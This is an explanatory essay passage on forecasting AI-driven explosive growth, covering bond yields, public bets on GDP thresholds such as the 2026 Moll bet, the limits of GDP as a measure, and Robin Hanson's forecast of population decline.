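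The survey's scenarios also stop at 2030. An economist who expects extremely capable AI in 2035 would have to choose the slow or moderate scenario and might still forecast fast growth for 2050. The calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with robots, because each scenario combines mental and physical abilities that could develop at different speeds. They think the effect is small because most written explanations reflected a similar interpretation of the scenarios.

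Over a century, it becomes hard to separate questions about AI, such as whether a machine can look after a confused patient at night, from questions about economics, such as whether the economy could grow rapidly without such a machine. Clancy and Besiroglu assume the same AI, but their estimates still differ by about 50 points, largely because they disagree about how quickly it would take over the remaining tasks.

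### What interest rates imply

If investors expected explosive growth, interest rates should already show it. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and many would rather borrow and spend some of that wealth early. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases lenders would demand a higher return. In a standard simplified model,

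real interest rate ≈ impatience + growth of consumption per person + yearly risk of death.

Expecting faster growth or a risk of human extinction raises the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. With impatience of 1 percent and growth of 2 percent, the real rate is about 3 percent. It rises to 31 percent if growth is 30 percent, and to 13 percent if growth stays at 2 percent but the yearly risk of extinction is 10 percent. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have made this argument since 2023, and they support it with international data in which higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real rates.

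Actual rates are far below these levels. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded around 2.5 percent in 2025, roughly what the model gives for ordinary growth. Their yield had risen from slightly below zero in late 2021, but most of that rise came before ChatGPT was released, while central banks were fighting inflation. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields tended to fall around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect much faster growth, yields should have risen.

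Bond yields are reasonable evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth before the 2050s, but they don't rule out a moderate probability. Suppose an extra dollar would be almost worthless to investors in an explosive future because they would already be so rich. If they give that future a 10 percent chance, they will pay about 10 percent less for a thirty-year bond. Spread over thirty years, that raises the yield by only 0.35 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among ordinary movements in bond markets. A 25 percent chance would add about 1 point and a 50 percent chance 2.3 points. Bond yields are therefore hard to reconcile with Besiroglu's probability if the explosion is due within thirty years, but they don't help us choose between Clancy's and the superforecasters'.

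Expected growth might not raise interest rates much, for several reasons. Someone who fears losing a job to AI should save more, especially since capital might soon earn most of the world's income. Greater uncertainty also encourages saving. If the gains went to a small number of owners, most lenders would not expect to become rich. Money would also keep more of its value if AI created new things worth buying, such as a longer life. Finally, investors could be wrong, though anyone who thinks so can profit only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to use the money.

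The greatest limitation of interest rates as evidence is their short horizon. Inflation-protected American bonds run for at most thirty years, and a few British ones for about fifty. A growth explosion in 2080 would barely affect the price of a bond that matures in 2056, and no bond market is useful for forecasting growth in 2126. Moll's wager on 15 percent growth implies a probability more directly, because the payout depends on growth.

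### Track records

Forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with eighteen months of results and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most, but he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent in September. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other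 important open problems.

The errors are smaller for questions about the economy than for questions about laboratory results. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that level by July. But Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected labour productivity to grow by 2.0 percent a year up to 2030, barely above the 2025 baseline of 1.9 percent.

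The people who expected slow economic change have been right so far, even though AI improved much faster than they expected. The fact that capability forecasts were too low therefore doesn't show that growth forecasts are too. This is limited support for the economists' view that growth depends only loosely on AI's abilities, because almost every theory predicted ordinary growth up to 2026. Besiroglu expected automation to be concentrated around the middle of the century, so his forecast has not yet been properly tested.

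According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters' most common view of AI's impact by 2040 rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Growth forecasts seem much less responsive. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of a separate panel from February 2026. That panel gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were little different.

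The record on capabilities is a good reason to raise estimates of the chance that advanced AI arrives, but a much weaker reason to raise estimates of the chance that explosive growth follows if it does. If the chance of arrival rises from 80 to 95 percent, the chance of a century without explosive growth falls from 48 to 38 percent using Besiroglu's estimate of the second probability, but only from 88 to 86 percent using the midpoint of Clancy's.

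## The 2026 bet on 15 percent growth and what GDP would record

In August 2026, on the social network X, the economist Benjamin Moll and four other people agreed to bet on whether AI would soon make American growth explosive. Unlike forecasters who answer a survey, they stood to lose something by being wrong, and they had to agree on a statistic, a deadline and a price. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll 2026) sets out the terms.

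### The terms

The fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its earlier peak within a year, by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on this, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against Albanie and Cohen. In total, Moll and Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000, or 4 to 1.

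The test compares each quarter with the highest figure for any quarter that ended at least a year earlier. Moll posted this clause to rule out rebounds from recessions. If GDP per person falls from 100 to 85 and returns to 100 a year later, it has grown 17.6 percent over that year, but the country is no richer than before the recession. To win the bet, the fast-growth side would need GDP per person to reach 115.

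MacAskill posted another clause, under which only humans count as population. If statisticians ever counted AI systems as people, output per person could fall even during an enormous boom. Counting one AI system for every human would halve the figure.

The bet ends as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, publishes figures for a quarter that meet the threshold. If no quarter does, the slow-growth side wins in early 2034. For results between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate. That precaution is sensible because even very fast growth could be close to the 15 percent threshold. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's research institute, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the last year before 2030. If population grew by 0.4 percent that year, growth per person would be 14.9 percent, and the fast-growth side would not yet have won.

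The bet may have grown since August. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), relaying the economist Arnold Kling's description, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has joined MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson has joined Moll's. Moll would now pay $80,000 if he loses or receive $20,000 if he wins, twice the August amounts. Neither newcomer is named in the August document, so these changes rest on a second-hand account. Hanson can take the slow-growth side without giving up the idea of a fourth growth mode, since all but one of the dates still open in his 2000 forecast fall after 2033.

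### Why the odds do not give a clean probability

Someone who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 20 percent. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, so 20 percent is only a point between their estimates.

Even that point depends on how much money is worth to the winner. As with bonds, an extra dollar matters less if explosive growth has made everyone richer. Let *m* be the value of a dollar after explosive growth, compared with its value after ordinary growth. The bet then breaks even at

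$$p = \frac{1}{1+4m}$$

| Value of a dollar after explosive growth (*m*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent |
| 0.87 | 22 percent |
| 0.5 | 33 percent |
| 0.25 | 50 percent |
| 0.1 | 71 percent |

The same figures apply to both sides, because the dollars Moll and Ho would lose would also matter less to them. If *m* is 0.5, Moll could put the chance of explosive growth at 30 percent and still expect to gain from the bet.

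One year of 15 percent growth would only slightly reduce what a dollar is worth to the winner. If that worth is inversely proportional to income, *m* is about 0.87. It could be far lower if the winner expected the boom to continue and make them ten times richer within a few years. The terms adjust all payments for consumer prices, which protects the winner against inflation but not against money mattering less to them as they get richer.

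MacAskill's case is different because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other risks to human survival. After growth had exploded, the good that $40,000 could do there would depend on whether the main dangers had passed.

Payment also requires people and institutions to survive. Nobody has put money in escrow, so each side relies on the other's reputation. If the government stopped publishing the figures, the bettors would have to choose an arbiter. If a winner has a 95 percent chance of being paid after ordinary growth and an 80 percent chance after an explosion, the break-even probability rises from 20 to 23 percent. Caplan made the extreme version of this point on Econlib (2017) about an earlier bet with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the end of the world. He wrote that he can't collect his winnings if the world ends, whatever the cause. A bettor who expects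 explosive growth to end quickly in catastrophe has little reason to take MacAskill's side, so the odds don't reflect that possibility.

Most of the stakes are also small for people with professional careers, and some of the reward is publicity. The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on Caplan's post, thought that such a bet is just a loan unless it is meant to get two prominent intellectuals to put predictions on record. This bet seems to serve that purpose well. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* calls it a genuine and important disagreement and sides with Moll.

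If a dollar keeps at least half its value, the probability that divides the two sides of the bet is between 20 percent and a little over a third. Both figures are far above the 2.75 percent chance that superforecasters gave in 2022 for a year of 15 percent world growth by 2100. But the five or seven people who volunteered for the bet are not a representative sample of any wider group.

### What the result would show about the century

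If the slow-growth side wins the bet in 2034, 92 of the hundred years to 2126 will remain. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to a new growth mode by 2126, including a 10 percent chance that it comes early enough for MacAskill to win the bet. If Moll wins, that person should lower the estimate to 44 percent (40 ÷ 90). Moll and Imas make no claim about the later part of the century.

The result would also not show how close growth came to 15 percent. If GDP per person grew by 12 percent a year from 2027 to 2033, it would more than double in seven years. Moll would win, even though the economy would look as if a new growth mode had begun.

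A win for the fast-growth side would be more informative, since few economists expect such growth, but one year would not establish a new growth mode. According to official statistics, the American economy grew by more than 17 percent in both 1941 and 1942, as the country mobilised for war, and then returned to its usual pace. If GDP per person rose by 15 percent in one year and then went back to growing by 2 percent a year, Americans in 2126 would be only 13 percent richer than if growth had been 2 percent throughout. Fast growth would have to continue for a decade or more after the bet was settled to show more than a one-time rise in the level of GDP.

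### Barnett's bets to 2043

Matthew Barnett, who asked Metaculus users about growth after human-level AI, made two longer bets in 2023, one with Ted Sanders and one with Caplan. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of both. Barnett wins the bet with Sanders if, in any year before 2043, the world's real output or its primary energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent. (Primary energy is energy as it comes from nature, such as coal, oil and sunlight, before anyone converts it to electricity.) The bet with Caplan covers only output.

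| Bet | Deadline | The fast-growth side wins if | Stakes, slow side against fast side | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moll and Ho against MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | end of 2033 | US GDP per person is 15 percent above its peak | $240,000 against $60,000 | 20 percent |
| Sanders against Barnett | start of 2043 | world output or energy use is over 30 percent above its peak | $4,000 against $1,000 in shares | 20 percent |
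| Caplan against Barnett | start of 2043 | world output is over 30 percent above its peak | $2,000 against $500 in shares | 20 percent |
| Caplan against Karnofsky | end of 2044 | world output is four times its 2024 level, or half of it | $5,000 against $1,000 | 17 percent |

Barnett's threshold is much harder to reach than MacAskill's. If the United States produces a quarter of world output and grows by 15 percent while other countries grow by 3 percent, world output rises by only 6 percent. For the world to grow by 30 percent while other countries still grew by 3 percent, the American economy would have to more than double in a year. Barnett would therefore win only if a boom spread widely or growth was extraordinary in the countries that had one.

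Caplan repeats his argument about bottlenecks, asking how output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to collect building permits. Barnett needs much less than a doubling to win the bet. But adding 30 percent to world output in a year would still take a lot of construction, unless nearly all the growth came from software.

The stakes are in an American share index fund, because Caplan expected that $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right. This removes much of the problem with *m*. If share prices rise as fast as incomes, the payment grows while each dollar loses value, and the two effects roughly cancel, unless the gains go mainly to new companies outside the index or higher interest rates hold share prices down.

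Outside estimates of Barnett's chances differ widely, and they come from forecasters who had little to lose by being wrong. In Metaculus's *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), 43 forecasters give Caplan an 85 percent chance and Barnett 15 percent. A play-money market on nearly the same event, reproduced in Mantic's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, stood at 45 percent in July 2025.

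The Sanders bet includes an energy clause in case GDP misses a boom. Karnofsky had the same worry when he bet with Caplan on whether the economy would become extremely strange by the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes Karnofsky's example of AI systems that produce huge amounts for purposes of their own. Such systems might belong to no country, and no human would buy their products, so official world output could omit this production even though the systems would still use energy.

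In the Karnofsky bet, Caplan is the judge, and he promises to count such production whatever the official figures show. His promise covers more cases than an energy clause but depends on his fairness. The bet also tests the size of the economy rather than its growth in any one year. Annual growth of 7.2 percent would quadruple output in twenty years, so Karnofsky could win without a single year that would satisfy Barnett's terms. He would also win if output halved, so the 17 percent break-even figure is for either outcome, not for fast growth alone.

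### How GDP treats a good that becomes cheap

GDP could also miss much of a boom in goods that people do buy. The economist Philip Trammell makes this argument in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026). If we leave aside investment, government and trade, statisticians calculate growth as

growth of real GDP = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity).

A good's share of spending depends on its price, and the price reflects what people would pay for one more unit. Water is vital, but people with running water pay little for another litre, so its share of spending is small.

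Suppose households spend 10 percent of their money on online lessons. Each year the price of a lesson falls by three quarters, and people respond by taking twice as many, so their spending on lessons halves. The quantity of everything else grows by 2 percent a year.

| Year | Lessons at the start of the year | Share of spending | GDP growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 percent | 11.8 percent |
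| 2 | 2 | 5 percent | 6.9 percent |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 5 | 16 | 0.6 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 10 | 512 | 0.02 percent | 2.0 percent |

(Official statistics average the weights of adjacent years, which would put the first year nearer 8 percent.) In year 10 the number of lessons rises by more than in the first nine years together, but this adds almost nothing to GDP growth. The GDP figures would show a short boom and then normal growth, even as the number of lessons exploded.

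Nothing so far shows an error in GDP, since people who already have 512 lessons may get little from another 512. Trammell shows that the formula measures living standards correctly provided that everybody has the same tastes and people divide their spending between goods in the same proportions however rich they are. Economists call such tastes homothetic. Real tastes are not homothetic, since a billionaire spends a smaller share on food than a poor person does.

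### Two futures with the same goods

When spending shares change with income, measured growth depends on the order in which the supplies of different goods grow. Suppose people spend 80 percent of their money on food and 20 percent on entertainment. Doubling the food supply smoothly lowers food's share to 50 percent, because people are nearly full. Doubling the supply of entertainment doesn't change the shares. In two possible futures, the supply of both goods doubles over fifteen years, but in a different order.

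- If food doubles before entertainment, the extra food adds 58 percent to GDP. Entertainment then doubles while it makes up half of spending, which adds 41 percent. Together GDP grows by 124 percent, or 5.5 percent a year.
- If entertainment doubles before food, it makes up only a fifth of spending and adds 15 percent. The food again adds 58 percent. Together GDP grows by 82 percent, or 4.1 percent a year.

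Both futures end with the same people consuming twice as much of everything. Better data collection would not remove the gap, because the calculation already assumes perfect measurement. Trammell's argument therefore differs from the common complaint that GDP omits free software and housework, an omission that better surveys could fix in principle.

New goods can make growth look slower while people become better off. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, imagine an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows 1 percent a year. As people get used to having plenty of food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, so GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. Without the quartet, people would have had the same amount of food and no music, yet GDP would eventually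 have been higher.

Still, life is usually better in countries with higher GDP, and in later decades within the same country. Trammell accepts this but doesn't think it tells us how to rank possible futures. In his simplest example, research effort raises output by 5 percent a year if it all goes into one good. If people divide it evenly among *n* goods, output of each good grows by 5 ÷ *n* percent. An economy with ten goods then grows by only 0.5 percent a year, but people might still prefer it to an economy with one.

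### Whether GDP would record a new mode

In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell applies this to an economy in which machines do all the work. A new good starts with almost no share of spending. Its share rises as it becomes affordable, then falls once people have nearly all they want. At any time, GDP mostly reflects goods in the middle of this cycle, which are still scarce. Each good might eventually become free and unlimited, as digital copies of old books already have, but by then people would be spending their money on newer goods. GDP growth could therefore stay moderate for a long time, even with no human tasks left slowing it.

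Trammell tentatively suggests that the same process helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady, since growth there now comes mostly from new kinds of goods rather than from more people. Horii (2024) reaches a related result in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, using a model in which a constant number of new goods appears each year. Measured GDP can then keep growing by a steady percentage even if the quantity, quality and variety of goods do not grow exponentially. Steady 2 percent growth in measured GDP is therefore weaker evidence about the pace of technology than it seems.

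Trammell puts the odds at about even that GDP growth never exceeds ten times today's rate, or around 30 percent a year for the world. If robots built everything, including more robots, growth would depend on how fast they could reproduce. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so he takes a growth rate around a million or more times today's as a natural central case for a fully automated world. But he also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, permanently limits GDP before growth passes the tenfold mark. In the remaining cases, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth peaks below that mark anyway, which brings the total to about one half (⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½).

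Trammell's argument is a strong warning that GDP could miss a boom, but a weaker case for forecasting slow growth. GDP would miss a boom only if people shifted most of their spending to goods whose supply grows slowly. There is still much unmet demand, especially in poor countries, for ordinary things such as houses, transport and medical care, and a large increase in those would show up in GDP. GDP also includes investment. If the production of machines made up a fifth of GDP and doubled in a year, that alone would add 20 percentage points to growth, though it would add less in later years if machine prices collapsed. Trammell himself told Epoch AI that it would be pretty weird if the effect kept growth near its present rate indefinitely.

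The problem also matters less for the Moll bet than for a forecast to 2126. Spending patterns can change only to a limited extent in seven years, so 15 percent growth would almost certainly mean a real boom. Over a century, most spending may go to goods not yet invented, so a forecaster who names a GDP threshold for 2126 is partly forecasting what people will want to buy.

### Energy, machines and computing as tests

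Energy is a stable measure because a joule in 2126 will be the same as a joule today. It would capture factories that GDP ignores, so it suits Barnett's bet with Sanders. It would miss a boom based on better medicines or more efficient software, which might need little extra power. It could also falsely suggest a boom if companies built vast data centres that turned out to be useless.

Energy use may respond slowly as well. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020), in *Past world economic production constrains current energy demands*, found that from 1980 to 2017 world energy use stayed proportional to the sum of all past output, adjusted for inflation. If that continued, energy use would grow by 30 percent in a year only when that year's output equalled 30 percent of everything produced before it, just as 2 percent growth requires output equal to 2 percent of that total. Output could pass Barnett's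 threshold many years before energy use did. AI might break the pattern, but the energy clause is more useful for catching growth that GDP fails to record than for detecting growth early.

In models where machines build machines, counting the machines comes closer to measuring the cause of growth. But a count has to either treat a toy robot and a chip factory alike or weight them, and weighting them by price brings back the problem with GDP. Trammell's alternative is to trace each dollar spent on a product back through its suppliers and calculate how it is divided between owners of capital and workers. If it all went to capital, production could in principle continue without people. For American semiconductors, the split has stayed at about half and half, although the detailed data appear only every five years. This measure would be a useful early sign of machines that reproduce themselves,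 but it measures the extent of automation rather than the rate of economic growth.

Computing power is the worst of the three measures when used alone. For decades it has grown faster than any of the thresholds in these bets while the economy grew at its usual pace, so a test based on it would have given a false positive for a new growth mode long ago. It is more useful for judging whether enough hardware exists to run a large AI workforce.

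If the question is how much better off people are, all three miss the point. Trammell and Jones propose a measure based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. If someone would pay $1,370 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is $13.7 million, the figure the American transport department uses. The idea is that people pay more for safety when their lives hold more that they value, including new goods, clean air and freedom. The formula is

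growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate.

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, this gives 6.0 + 1.0 − 4.7, or 2.3 percent a year. Trammell and Jones conclude that lifetime well-being may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while the conventional method gives roughly a doubling. Their result depends heavily on the interest rate. The 4.7 percent rate is 1 point above the yield on short-term government debt, and a rate 4 points above that yield would turn the gain into a fall of more than half. The baseline figures also show well-being falling by 0.5 percent a year since 1980, which is hard to believe.

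The claim that AI will start a new growth mode is about output, so GDP has to remain the main test, with energy use as a check on production that GDP leaves out. The writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet that the economy would stay "normal" until February 2029. Kling reports in *AI and the Economy* that deBoer's terms include unemployment, wages and inequality as well as GDP. Those extra indicators would detect social upheaval, but mass unemployment can also happen in an economy that is not growing.

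## Robin Hanson's forecast of population decline and a pause in innovation

Robin Hanson, who proposed the growth-mode model, thinks the world economy will most likely start to shrink around the middle of this century and innovation will nearly stop for several hundred years. Most other people who doubt that AI will start a new growth mode expect growth to continue at roughly its present rate. Hanson still believes that human-level AI would make growth explode, but he thinks it will probably arrive too late to prevent the decline.

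### How Hanson's forecast changed

In his 2004 essay, Hanson expected a new growth mode within about seven more doublings of the economy. He describes his change of mind in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. His default future used to be the one most economists assume, a rapidly growing and closely connected world, and he mocked science fiction set centuries ahead in which technology had barely improved. His default future now includes "a several century economic decline and innovation pause starting in ~40 years".

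In this forecast, population falls because people have too few children. It recovers only when insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, have grown enough to offset the decline among everyone else. Their resistance to new technology would put them at little disadvantage, because little new technology would be appearing. Hanson allows "off chances" that human-level AI or much longer lives come before the pause in innovation, or that world elites solve the fertility problem.

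Hanson repeated the forecast on 4 October 2026 in *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*. He writes that world population will start to fall in about thirty years, and that innovation in science, engineering and business will then "grind to a halt". The post does not mention AI. In February he argued in *AI is Acceleration* that most worries about AI are really worries about the future in general, which AI might bring sooner. He added that recent events had taught us little about AI's effect on society.

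### Human-level AI around 2150

Around 2022, when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, a magazine asked several people for the year by which AI would have an even chance of matching most humans in every intellectual domain. Hanson answered roughly 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*. He said he was very uncertain but "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years". AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his earlier estimate of at least a century and perhaps several.

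Hanson points out that impressive AI demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that each time many people thought human-level AI was close. He made that mistake himself in 1983, when he left graduate school, and then spent nine years in AI research. He now prefers to look at what the economy pays for. It pays far more for human workers than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. AI's share was tiny when he wrote, and had been rising very slowly.

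Hanson expects world output to double every few months, or faster, once AI costs no more to rent than a human worker. A typical factory takes only a few months to produce goods worth what it cost to build, so he thinks the economy could double that fast once factories also made their own workers. His forecast of a century without a new growth mode therefore depends on such AI arriving late. Anyone who accepts his economics but expects such AI by 2050 should forecast explosive growth.

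### How much innovation is left

Hanson uses a version of the idea-production equation. He assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and notes that firms and governments have had little success in raising that rate by other means. If a falling population shrinks the economy, innovation slows too.

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he estimates how much progress remains. He assumes that the economy doubles every *D* years until it peaks, then halves every *H* years for ever. A shrinking economy produces only a finite amount, however long it lasts, so Hanson asks how many years a growing economy would need to produce the same total:

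$$T = D\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{H}{D}\right)$$

Hanson sets *D* at 23.9 years, its average since 1980, and puts the peak 30 years ahead. If the economy then halves every 60 years, its total output after the peak equals about 87 years of output at the peak rate. An economy that kept growing would produce that much in 43 years. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation. Hanson uses population as a proxy for the economy to link each halving time to a birth rate.

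| Population halves every | Children per woman | Innovation left | Doublings of the economy in that time at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.05 | 58 years' worth | 2.4 |
| 60 years | 1.48 | 73 years' worth | 3.1 |
| 120 years | 1.77 | 92 years' worth | 3.8 |

(Hanson pairs the last row with 1.68 children. That figure fits a stable population at 2.0 children per woman, while his other two assume 2.1.)

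Hanson had expected the next mode within about seven doublings, but even the slowest decline leaves fewer than four, as the last column shows. His date for human-level AI, 2150, was 128 years away in 2022. If he meant 128 years of ordinary progress, no row of the table provides enough, and human-level AI would not arrive until after growth resumed centuries later.

### Jones's model of growth with a shrinking population

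Charles Jones has worked out what the idea-production equation implies if population shrinks for ever and the number of researchers falls with it. New ideas keep coming but more and more slowly, so the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling:

$$\frac{A_{\text{final}}}{A_{\text{start}}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta g}{\lambda \eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here *g* is the growth rate of ideas when the decline begins and η is the yearly rate at which population falls. Living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero.

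The next table uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from earlier, a starting *g* of 1.25 percent, and a population that halves every 60 years. All levels are relative to the start of the decline.

| Years since the decline began | Population | Income per person | Growth of income per person | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 percent | 1 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.8 percent | 1.02 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 0.5 percent | 0.87 |
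| 120 | 0.25 | 2.1 | 0.2 percent | 0.52 |
| In the limit | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The final income represents 50 years of ordinary progress, close to the 43 that Hanson's formula gives for the time after the peak. The figures are similar because both calculations treat progress as depending only on how much research people have ever done, not on when they did it. Hanson's formula assumes this, and it is true of the stock of ideas in the equation if λ is 1.

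Hanson's and Jones's accounts are more alike than they sound, because Hanson describes total output and Jones describes living standards. In the table, world output stays above its starting level for about 35 years after population begins to fall. One reader of the innovation post on Overcoming Bias objected that in this scenario productivity would never decline, innovation would continue forever at a slower rate, and each generation would be richer than the last.

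Income per person would not fall in the model, so "decline" is a misleading word for what people would experience. But the gains would be small compared with those from ordinary growth. If ordinary growth continued for 30 years before the decline, income per person would level off at about 4.5 times today's, while a century of 2 percent growth would raise it sevenfold.

National experience seems to support the optimistic reading, but it is limited evidence about what would happen if the world's population shrank. Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* points out that total output can still rise if labour productivity grows faster than employment falls. China's population has been shrinking for four years and Japan's for fifteen, but both countries can use ideas from places where population is still growing.

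Jones's model also implies that a society that would do best with a growing population can get stuck in decline if it waits too long to change course. By then it has so few people relative to its existing knowledge that an extra person adds little to that knowledge.

### When population will peak

Hanson's 30 years to the peak would place it in the 2050s, earlier than the main projections do. The United Nations' 2024 projections show population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation forecast that it would peak at 9.7 billion in 2064 and fall to 8.8 billion by 2100. If the peak is instead 60 years away and the halving time is still 60 years, Hanson's formula gives 103 years' worth of innovation, slightly more than the century he calls the most we should expect.

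Recent birth figures suggest an earlier population peak. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself, which even wars and pandemics had not caused before. They were surprised that the fall in fertility was concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. According to Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, fertility is now higher in Tokyo than in Mexico City or Bogotá. The UN assumes that very low birth rates will recover a little. If they do not, population will peak sooner than the UN projects.

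Low fertility takes decades to shrink a population, because many people alive today are young and have not yet had children. The decline also starts slowly. In the Seattle forecast, population falls by 10 percent in the 36 years after the peak, whereas halving every 60 years would cut it by a third. Hanson's sudden switch therefore exaggerates the early losses. He mentions that his model also errs in the other direction, because it keeps growth at full speed until the peak, while growth would probably slow earlier.

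### More researchers and larger families

Only about one person in 800 does research, so a smaller population could still supply more researchers than today's does. In *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, Kenny (2023) treats wider access to research as the main way to prolong rapid progress. If the share of people who do research rose to 1 percent just as the decline began, income per person in the example above would level off at about six times its starting level instead of 2.5 times.

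That is a large gain, but it assumes that the new researchers are as productive as the present ones. Kenny gives reasons to doubt this. Researchers are getting older, it takes longer to learn enough to add anything new, and discoveries require more collaboration. Public money may be scarcer too. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argues in an interview on The Freedom Frequency that as retirees come to dominate elections, spending on pensions and health care crowds out roads, schools and defence. The share of people in research also can't rise for ever, so there is a limit to how much raising it can help. Even so, Kenny sees no cause for panic.

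Another reader of Hanson's post cited the Black Death, which killed about half of Europe's people shortly before the Renaissance. This is a weak counterexample, because Europe's population later recovered and Hanson forecasts a decline that lasts for centuries.

Birth rates could also rise again. Hanson thinks large enough payments to parents would raise them, and that governments could borrow the money. But he doubts that elites would accept the harm to things they value, such as gender equality and long schooling. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* he estimates that cultures once corrected harmful habits of this kind in about 50 years but would now need about 275. The second figure is little more than a guess, because Hanson got it by asking five AI language models how much slower the correction had become and taking the middle answer, about 5.5 times.

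His alternative is that high-fertility groups replace everyone else. He reports that the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) double in number every twenty years, as Christians did for three centuries under Rome. If the two groups total about 2.5 million today, they would reach 80 million in a century at that rate. If everyone else peaks at 9 billion in the 2050s and then halves every 60 years, the two groups would make up about 2 percent of humanity in 2126 and become a majority only around 2210.

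The groups would also have to keep nearly all their children through nine doublings. Commenters on Overcoming Bias disagree about whether they can. One doubts that conditions resemble those of early Christianity, while another cites evidence that fewer Amish leave than before. Even if Hanson is right about these groups, they would do little to restore growth within a hundred years.

### The race between AI and depopulation

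Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI would let the economy keep growing, with machines replacing the missing people, but he thinks such AI will be hard to build in time. In *Is progress possible in an empty world?*, Pethokoukis (2026) calls the simultaneous rise of AI and decline of population an amazing coincidence.

Researchers could continue to improve AI long after population began to fall, so there is no sharp deadline for developing it. In Jones's model, more than half of the progress that remains after population peaks happens in the first 60 years. AI would need to do only research, not every human job. If the human population halves every 60 years, keeping the world's research workforce at today's ten million would take about 115,000 AI researchers in the first year and five million after 60 years.

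Keeping income growth near 2 percent is harder, because research effort has to grow by 4 percent a year. That would take more than 100 million AI researchers after 60 years. Trammell and Korinek estimated that the chips of early 2026 could already run ten million, so hardware is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The outcome depends more on whether AI can do the work, including experiments that now need human hands.

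The open problems that AI solved in 2026 and Todd's review of past forecasts both make 2150 look too late, at least for research done at a desk. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy quickly changed his mind. In October 2025 he thought AI agents needed another decade of work. Two months later he tried some new ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

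Specialists now debate much earlier dates for AI than Hanson's. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50 percent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Both men work on AI and may lean towards early dates. But the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median date for AI to automate non-physical work is 2050, which is still before Hanson's population peak.

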